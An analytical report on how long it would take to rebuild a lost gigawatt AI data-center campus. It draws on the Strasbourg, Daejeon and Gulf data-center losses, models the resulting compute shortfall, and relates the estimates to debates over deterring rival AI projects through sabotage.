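The Abilene expansion changed hands even faster than Colossus 1, but Microsoft took over a construction project rather than a working data center. On March 7, 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped the expansion after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta considered leasing the site, and Nvidia helped arrange the talks. By March 30, Microsoft had taken it, according to w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026). The plan was for two buildings and a power plant, and site preparation had begun.

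The change of tenant to Microsoft took about three weeks, but the first building isn't due until mid-2027, about 15 months later, according to Ben's Bites' *Microsoft will lease Crusoe's 900 MW data center in Abilene, Texas*. Microsoft didn't have to find a site or a developer.

The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* puts the capacity at roughly 700 MW. Both figures could be right, since 700 MW of IT power would need about 900 MW of facility power at the usual ratio of 1.3.

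### How much capacity there is to move to

The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. One gigawatt is

1 ÷ 15.7 = 6.4 percent

of that. Finding 6 percent sounds manageable, but most sites are small. Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have more than 1 GW of IT power each. The five largest sites hold 4.4 GW between them, which leaves an average of 120 MW at each of the other 94. An owner that wanted a gigawatt from those would have to take over eight or nine entire data centers.

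The sites typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, which leaves 3 to 6 GW unused. A newcomer could use very little of that, because a cluster that is idle for part of the day still has a tenant.

Epoch AI's total includes capacity already in use, so it doesn't show how much a new customer could rent. There seems to be little available. Anthropic had plenty of money but still rented from a direct competitor. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) quotes Justin Copie, who runs a partner company of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), as saying that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. Copie has a commercial interest in Amazon's expansion, but Anthropic's shortage also suggests that capacity is scarce.

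Long contracts tie up much of the rest. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX runs through May 2029 and is worth nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either company can end it with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX lost Colossus 2, it could take Colossus 1 back from Anthropic in three months, a month less than xAI needed to build the first cluster there. Colossus 1 would replace only about 19 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and Anthropic would have to find capacity elsewhere.

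### Why scattered sites may not suit one training run

A company can serve its users from many sites, because each request needs only a small group of chips. A large training run is harder to split. The chips work on different batches of data, then combine their results and update the model before the next step. If the chips are at different sites, those results have to travel between the sites.

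Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that each site must send two bytes per parameter after every step. That is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Over a link that carries 1 terabit per second, the transfer takes

16 ÷ 1 = 16 seconds.

If each step takes 20 seconds of computing and the 16-second transfer can't overlap with it, the whole run takes 80 percent longer. With a link a tenth as fast, the transfer takes 160 seconds and the chips are idle almost 90 percent of the time.

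Developers can reduce the problem by compressing the results, sending them while the chips work on something else, or exchanging them less often, although less frequent exchange can affect how well the model learns. Microsoft built a dedicated network to train across its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, but an owner that had just rented eight unrelated data centers would have no such network. The owner would probably also have a mixture of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which need different software.

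Even a single site in Epoch AI's data may not be one cluster, because Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to count buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them.

A company that loses one large cluster but has a second can move the work of serving users to scattered rented sites and keep the remaining cluster for training.

### Strasbourg, 2021

No disaster has yet destroyed a gigawatt AI campus, so the evidence on physical losses comes from smaller data centers. The French cloud company OVHcloud had four of them, SBG1 to SBG4, on one site in Strasbourg. On March 10, 2021, a fire that started in SBG2 spread through the whole building. It also partly destroyed four of the twelve rooms in SBG1, according to the official French investigation report, BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du stockage de données OVH* (2022).

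A fire at OVHcloud's Strasbourg site destroyed 14,046 servers in the SBG2 data center, according to the company's *Información actualizada sobre la situación en Estrasbourg* (2021). Firefighters could work only after the power was off across the site, so all four data centers stopped. SBG3 was operational again on March 18, according to OVHcloud's *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* (2021). The next day, smoke in an SBG1 battery room led to another power cut for SBG1 and SBG4, and the restart resumed on March 22.

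Meanwhile, the company was replacing the lost servers elsewhere. It released 2,000 from stock on the morning of the fire and raised production at its own factory from 1,500 a week to more than 3,000. By April 23, about six weeks after the fire, it had delivered 14,472 servers in other data centers, slightly more than the fire had destroyed. It had also fully recovered 113,000 of the 120,000 affected services, or 94 percent.

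OVHcloud also saved many servers that had only been exposed to soot. More than 80 specialists cleaned as many as 700 servers a day at SBG3. The company never restarted SBG1, but it cleaned the usable servers there and moved them to neighboring buildings. That took longer, and 150 of them had still not been reconnected on April 23.

Computer Weekly reports that a new €30 million data center, SBG5, opened on the site eighteen months after the fire. OVHcloud used the "future SBG5" as its headquarters during the recovery in 2021, so the project had started before the fire and the eighteen months are not a clean measure of rebuilding time.

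### Daejeon, 2025

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at the South Korean government's main data center in Daejeon. The fire stopped 709 government systems, including those for postal deliveries and mobile identity cards. All of them were running again after 95 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

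Moving systems to another site was the slower way to recover. The fire had destroyed one computer room with 96 systems, and officials first planned to move them all to a cloud in the city of Daegu (The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire'*). By October 13 they had chosen only 20 systems for the move, The Asia Business Daily reports, and they eventually moved 13. They put the rest on new equipment in surviving rooms at Daejeon.

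All 696 systems that stayed in Daejeon were working by November 14, the 50th day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*. The last of the 13 systems moved to Daegu was not working until December 29. At least part of the difference is probably because engineers in Daejeon could copy the setup of the old rooms, while each move to Daegu required consultations with a ministry and a private cloud provider.

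The government never recovered some data because it had no backup of G-Drive, the online storage that officials used for their work. It now plans to move the aging Daejeon center gradually to other sites.

### The Gulf, 2026

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are physically separate data centers that can back each other up. Many customers had planned for the loss of one zone. Their plans failed because the UAE region lost two of its three zones at once, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains.

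Customers that could move to another region recovered first. The news outlet EnterpriseAM reported that the delivery company Talabat and the ride-hailing company Careem were soon back up, while a large bank's app was still down. EnterpriseAM had moved its own website to another AWS region and restored missing data by hand from local copies.

Recovery has gone far worse at the damaged sites. At the end of April, AWS expected that fully restoring the UAE region would take several months (Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*). On September 15 it announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026)). It also could not recover data that customers had stored only at those sites. The damage in Bahrain affected several availability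 zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)).

By then most customers had restored their operations in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach. Six months after the strikes, AWS had not repaired the worst-hit sites. It was working on replacement infrastructure but gave no completion date.

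### How far these cases apply to a gigawatt campus

| Event | Recovery of service | Recovery of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, Mar 2021 | 94 percent of services within 44 days, mostly through servers elsewhere or in surviving buildings | SBG3 after 8 days; new data center after 18 months |
| Daejeon, Sep 2025 | 13 relocated systems after 95 days | 696 systems after 50 days, in surviving rooms |
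| UAE and Bahrain, Mar 2026 | Some companies soon afterward; most customers by September | No date as of September |

The losses were small compared with a large AI data center. The servers destroyed in Strasbourg drew about 7 MW in total, assuming 500 watts each, which is high for ordinary servers. A campus with a gigawatt of facility power has at least 100 times that much power for its computers.

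OVHcloud also had many other data centers where it could host its customers. The fire destroyed only about 3.5 percent of its roughly 400,000 servers, which were spread across 32 data centers. By contrast, Colossus 2 has 79 percent of the IT power at SpaceX's two Colossus sites. A company with many large campuses, such as Amazon or Google, is more like OVHcloud.

Replacing the hardware would take longer too. OVHcloud built its own servers and could increase production at its own factory, whereas most AI companies depend on chips that other customers have already ordered. The newest AI racks also need liquid cooling and more than 100 kilowatts each, so an owner could not install them in just any empty computer room.

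The recovery in Daejeon's surviving rooms suggests that a campus that lost one of its eight buildings might be able to restore the lost capacity in the other seven. That would require spare power and cooling, which those buildings may not have because owners usually fill a hall with chips as soon as they can.

Backing up data is easier for a training run than for a government or a bank. A full copy of the trillion-parameter model, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, might take 14 terabytes. Sending it to another site at 100 gigabits per second takes about 19 minutes, so a company can keep a recent copy far away. If it lost the original site, it would lose little more than the training done since that copy was made.

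## Estimating how long a lost gigawatt would take to rebuild

An owner that lost a gigawatt campus could probably have a full replacement running in one and a half to three years, if it had somewhere to build and a claim on new chips. Some capacity would return much sooner, so the total computing lost depends on when each part comes back, not just on the completion date.

### Adding up the shortfall

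Let R(t) be the capacity that the owner has recovered t months after the loss:

R(t) = rented + repaired + newly built.

Suppose the lost campus had 1 GW of facility power, or about 769 MW of IT power at the usual facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3. If R(t) is the capacity restored by month t, in gigawatts, the shortfall is 1 − R(t). The total loss, in gigawatt-months, is the sum of the monthly shortfalls until all the capacity is back. If nothing comes back for ten months and then everything does, the owner loses 10 gigawatt-months. If half comes back after two months and the rest after ten, the loss is 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6 gigawatt-months.

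For a 1 GW site, this number is also how many months late a training run would finish, if the run was still going when the last of the capacity returned and could use the partial capacity available before then.

The first newly built capacity arrives after

D + max(S, P, C) + F months.

As in an ordinary build, S, P and C are the waits for the shell, the power and the chips, and F is the time for final fit-out and commissioning. D is the time before construction can start, while the owner decides what to do, clears the wreckage or finds another site, and arranges the money.

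D is hard to estimate because nobody has had to rebuild a campus of this size. xAI spent about two months looking for a city and preparing before starting the 122-day build of Colossus 1, and Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion in about three weeks. Three months seems a fair guess for an owner with cash and a site in mind. Ordinary projects can take a year or more over the same steps. The owner can order chips and turbines during this time, so the wait for them may start before construction does.

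### Three rebuilds based on real projects

The table uses the timing of real projects to estimate how long the lost gigawatt would take to rebuild, assuming no capacity is rented or repaired. All power figures use the ratio of 1.3.

| Type of rebuild | Based on | First capacity | Full gigawatt | Gigawatt-months lost | Lost if D is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready building | Colossus 1 | 0.16 GW in month 4 | Not reached | 13.7 by month 15.5, and rising | 16.7 by month 18.5, and rising |
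| Warehouse with on-site gas | Colossus 2 | 0.31 GW in month 7.7 | Month 15.5 | 12.3 | 15.3 |
| Greenfield, buildings in parallel | New Carlisle | 0.52 GW in month 16 | Month 25 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| Greenfield, staggered buildings | Abilene | 0.13 GW in month 16 | Month 29 | 24.0 | 27.0 |

#### A ready building

If the owner already has the chips and an empty building with live power, only the final work remains. Colossus 1 started from close to this position and had about 120 MW of IT power after four months. An owner with power and cooling already in place might finish sooner.

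The recovery curve rises to 0.16 GW in month 4 and stays there, so the owner would keep losing 0.84 gigawatt-months every month. Replacing the whole gigawatt this way would take seven such buildings at once. One building is more useful as a stopgap while the owner fits out a large warehouse. Running it from month 4 would cut the loss in the warehouse case from 12.3 gigawatt-months to 10.5.

#### A warehouse with its own gas turbines

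On Epoch AI's dates for Colossus 2, a rebuild would have nothing running for almost eight months. It would then have about a third of a gigawatt for five and a half months and nearly two-thirds for ten weeks, before passing a full gigawatt. The loss is

7.7 × 1 + 5.5 × (1 − 0.31) + 2.3 × (1 − 0.64) = 12.3 gigawatt-months.

This assumes that each block of capacity arrived all at once on its recorded date. If capacity grew steadily between those dates, the loss would be closer to 11. But the last date is an estimate, and a later one would increase the loss.

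#### A greenfield campus

An owner rebuilding on cleared land would have no capacity for 16 months. At New Carlisle's pace, the owner would then have about half a gigawatt, rising to 0.81 GW in month 22 and a full gigawatt in month 25. Abilene opened just as soon but with much less capacity, so rebuilding at its pace would lose another 4.5 gigawatt-months.

Colossus 2's advantage over New Carlisle comes entirely from opening eight months sooner. After opening, New Carlisle had the smaller shortfall (3.5 gigawatt-months, compared with 4.6 for Colossus 2) because it started with seven buildings.

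#### What the lost computing is worth

Newkirk and colleagues treat the market price of an H100, $2.40 an hour, as a lower bound on the value of idle chips, since an owner that couldn't earn that much by using a chip could rent it out instead. With Colossus 2's mix of chips, the lost campus would have had about 900,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $1.6 billion a month at that price. The financial model in the Carnegie Endowment's policy report *The Compute Coalition* assumes $10 an hour for a newer GB200 chip in use 70 percent of the time. That comes to about $1.8 billion a month.

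In the warehouse case, the owner would therefore lose computing worth roughly $20 billion. The building would cost about $9 billion for 769 MW, based on the average of $11.7 million per megawatt cited in the World Economic Forum's *Geo-Economics and Politics* (2026). The owner could pay twice the normal price for the building and still be better off if that finished the whole rebuild six months sooner.

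Crusoe has paid about that much extra for speed. According to Cleanview, a powered shell without chips typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, while Crusoe's chief executive put its data centers at $19.2 billion, including their gas plants.

### What would speed up a rebuild

A damaged campus might still have its grid connection, which could be worth more than any building because an owner with a live substation doesn't have to wait for a new one. Cleanview reports that this wait has grown from two years to as many as seven in Northern Virginia, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests for new connections.

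If the buildings are gone but the power is on and the chips arrive in time, the owner could reach first operation in ten months, compared with 16 on a new site. Ten months is the sum of the six that groundwork and the first shell took at Abilene and the four that preparing and filling the factory took at Colossus 1. If the owner then added buildings at New Carlisle's pace, it would lose about 13.5 gigawatt-months before allowing for D, almost as little as in the warehouse case. Usable foundations would save more time. The ten-month figure is a target rather than a forecast, because no company has yet combined these speeds.

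The owner would also have the drawings, the equipment list and probably many of the people who built the campus. Its old permits might cover an identical replacement. If it had to move, it might be able to buy a site that already has permits. An industry operator told the Carnegie Endowment that outside firms often prepare such sites and sell them to the big technology companies.

Approval can be quick where the government wants the project. Texas approved ten gas turbines at Abilene in eleven days in January 2025, while Mississippi took about seven months to decide on the permanent plant at Southaven. After a major loss, a government could also use emergency powers to shorten reviews or move the owner up the queue for equipment. Epoch AI thinks that political will and heavy upfront spending could shorten lead times, but notes that there is little evidence on how much time the extra money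 would save.

It could buy fuel cells, which the Carnegie Endowment says take only three to four months to arrive but cost much more than other on-site power sources.

### What would slow it down

The owner would compete with every other developer for mobile turbines, electrical equipment and crews. If several campuses were lost at once, their owners would also compete with one another. Suppose two owners follow the warehouse schedule but share the same supply of turbines and workers, so that each step after the first opening takes twice as long. Each would lose 17 gigawatt-months instead of 12.3. They would also bid to rent the same spare computers.

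An owner who fears another loss might spread the capacity over several smaller sites. Each would need its own land, permits and power, and the sites would have to be connected well enough to train across them. The owner might also add protection that the first campus lacked. Both changes would give up some of the advantage of reusing the old design.

Lenders and insurers may hesitate for the same reason. The Carnegie Endowment cites the head of Constellation Energy, a large power supplier, who asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that was exposed to attack. It also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the largest cloud companies will pay for about half of data center spending through 2029 from their own cash. Using its own cash, Amazon could start rebuilding before its insurer paid. A developer that had borrowed to build the first campus might have to wait for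 the insurance payment and then persuade its lenders to lend again.

The high cost of data centers, which the World Economic Forum suggests makes physical damage slow to reverse, mostly delays owners that depend on outside finance. A rich owner loses more money from six months without computing than it would spend on the building, so it has a strong reason to start rebuilding immediately.

### How long replacement chips take

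Replacement chips can be among the longest waits. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, new orders faced waits of 26 to 40 weeks for Nvidia's B300 chip and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300 version, which comes in complete racks. Suppliers expected to fill most orders from the previous two quarters in the second or third quarter of 2027, so some buyers will wait longer than 40 weeks. Existing orders were largely unaffected, which helps an owner that can divert chips from another of its projects. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) puts Nvidia's quarterly revenue at $96.2 billion. At Bye's rough figure of $20 billion for a gigawatt's chips, a replacement set equals about 19 days of that revenue. But Nvidia has indicated that supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year,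 so filling the replacement order would make another customer wait. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that Nvidia is paying six suppliers to expand and that the added supply should arrive between 2027 and 2028.

### Whether others could repeat Colossus

Colossus 2 is the fastest gigawatt build on record, and the fastest of many builds is a poor guide to how long the next one will take. Suppose twenty equally good builders have build times that average 16 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months. The fastest would typically take about 8.5 months through luck alone, and the same builder could expect to take 16 months the next time.

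xAI set records at two sites in a row, so its speed probably wasn't just luck. At both sites, it had an existing building, generators on trailers and early access to chips. An owner with all three might come close to xAI's times, but for other owners, the times other builders have achieved are a better guide.

Meta built the fastest project in the SynMax study but was slower than average overall, so a company that builds quickly at one site may not be able to do so at every site.

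The Carnegie Endowment calculated the time from the start of construction to first operation for twenty American sites in Epoch AI's database, some of them unfinished. Sites that relied mainly on on-site power averaged 13 months, and those that relied on the grid averaged 25. The Carnegie Endowment then raised its estimates to 18 and 30 months because it judged that grid queues were getting longer, that Epoch AI may tend to pick unusually large and fast projects, and that Colossus 1 was unrepresentative because it ran turbines before it had air permits.

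It also assumes that a data center takes another year to fill up after it first opens. If capacity grows steadily over that year, the average shortfall is half a gigawatt, and the losses are

on-site power: 18 + 12 × 0.5 = 24 gigawatt-months

grid power: 30 + 12 × 0.5 = 36 gigawatt-months.

These are two and three times the loss in the warehouse case, though they may include some of the time in D, because the Carnegie Endowment prefers counting from a project's announcement. Its model is for a 100 MW data center, and filling a gigawatt in a year would be fast. PitchBook's investor note *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) estimates a longer construction time, with 18 to 24 months for the shell of a large data center. New Carlisle had at least seven complete buildings in use after that long.

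These averages could also be too pessimistic for a determined owner, because they include projects that waited for tenants, changed their designs or had little reason to hurry. For a well-funded owner without an empty warehouse, a loss of 20 to 25 gigawatt-months seems more realistic than 12.

Location can matter even more. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a data center on the Indian grid would take 39 months to begin operating. It also cites a 720 MW data center in Northumberland, England, that is due to open in 2030 and be completed in 2036.

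Both Colossus sites were also built in peacetime, so suppliers could send crews and equipment to Memphis without worrying about attacks. Six months after the strikes in the Gulf, Amazon still had no date for replacing its worst-hit data centers there. That delay may be due more to the danger and the damage than to the difficulty of construction, but an owner rebuilding after an attack could face the same conditions.

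Finally, new capacity may not run reliably at first. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling problems. If a new hall works only 80 percent of the time, the owner has recovered only 80 percent of its capacity, even if the hall looks finished in satellite images.

### Which delays cost the most

The next table changes one thing at a time in the warehouse case, starting from a D of three months. The rows on new chips assume that the first cluster starts running two months after the first racks arrive, as it did at Colossus 1.

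| Change | Months to a full gigawatt | Gigawatt-months lost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Construction starts after 1 month | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Construction starts after 12 months | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Chips take 40 weeks, ordered on the day of the loss | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Chips take 40 weeks, ordered when construction starts | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Each step after the first opening takes twice as long | 26.3 | 20.0 |
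| Lost chips were as inefficient as those at Colossus 1 | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| Owner rents 0.3 GW from month 2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Half the campus restarts in month 2 | 16.2 | 7.4 |

Having half the campus survive makes the biggest difference, because the owner gets that capacity back while the rest is still under construction. Renting also provides capacity during the rebuild, so it cuts the loss by a third even though it doesn't bring the completion date forward. Anthropic took over more than 0.3 GW at Colossus 1 within about six weeks, so the rental timing is plausible if anyone has that much capacity to offer.

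Delays at the start lose the most capacity. Each extra month before the first opening loses a full gigawatt-month, compared with 0.69 for a month's delay between the first and second clusters and 0.36 for one just before the end. The owner should therefore spend first on whatever is holding up the first hall, even if that is a dispute with an insurer.

A 40-week wait for chips adds little to the rebuilding time if the owner orders them on the day of the loss, because the building and its power take almost as long. If the owner waits until construction starts to order, it loses another three gigawatt-months. A well-run owner might order the chips before knowing where they would go, though it would need to be sure that the new building could cool them.

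The row on inefficient chips measures the loss by the site's computing capacity rather than its power. New chips do more work per megawatt, so the second cluster would restore about 89 percent of the lost computing capacity with 64 percent of the lost power. This saves little time because the new chips can't be used until there is somewhere to run them.

### What the debate over deterrence assumes

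Much of the published argument about recovery times comes from a debate about national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat deters less if the rival can quickly replace what it loses.

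In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect recovery to be slow. They argue that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips "for months or years". They think protecting the data centers and chip supply would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind its competitors. They also argue that deterrence can be useful even against a rival that keeps developing AI, because the rival has to divert resources from research to protection.

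Wildeford and Delaney take the opposite view in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They point out that a developer can rebuild a data center and move its training to other sites in the meantime. Better methods for training across many locations would make any one site less important. They claim that sabotage is much less certain to succeed than a nuclear strike, not that it would have no effect. A state may not threaten sabotage if it doubts that the threat would work.

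Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later gave the dispute a number. He counts sabotage as effective if it delays AI development in the target country by at least six months, and puts the chance that the whole theory holds at about

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25 percent.

The three factors are the chances that a state would expect a rival's superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that the state would then act and cause a six-month delay, and that the rival would back down. These are mostly judgments about politics, so they don't mean that a lost data center has a 25 percent chance of taking six months to replace. Delaney also notes that computing is now very centralized, and thinks that damage to electronics and the grid across a whole country could set AI back by years.

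Neither side gives a construction schedule. The closest substitute is in OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary of an April 2025 report that warned attacks could disrupt data centers for months. The summary doesn't explain the basis for that figure.

The two sides are partly talking about different losses. A project confined to one gigawatt campus would be delayed by more than six months in every row of the sensitivity table, even with half the campus still working, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja. The same loss would matter much less to a whole country. SynMax estimates that the United States added about 11 GW of data center capacity in 2025, or one gigawatt roughly every five weeks. That rate supports Wildeford and Delaney, although much of the new capacity belongs to other companies and some of it isn't meant for AI.

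The disagreement over chip supply is more important. All the rebuild times above assume that factories keep producing chips. If they stopped, C would become by far the longest wait, since Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. An owner could have its building and power ready within a year and then wait several more years for chips. Hendrycks and Khoja's "months or years" is reasonable in that case, but much too long for a single lost campus with normal chip supplies.

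RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson about deterrence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, partly to discourage conflict. An adversary has less to gain from attacking a data center if its owner can keep working elsewhere and rebuild quickly. Spare capacity at a second site, a live grid connection and a place in the queue for chips would help the owner do this, and would be just as useful after an accidental fire.
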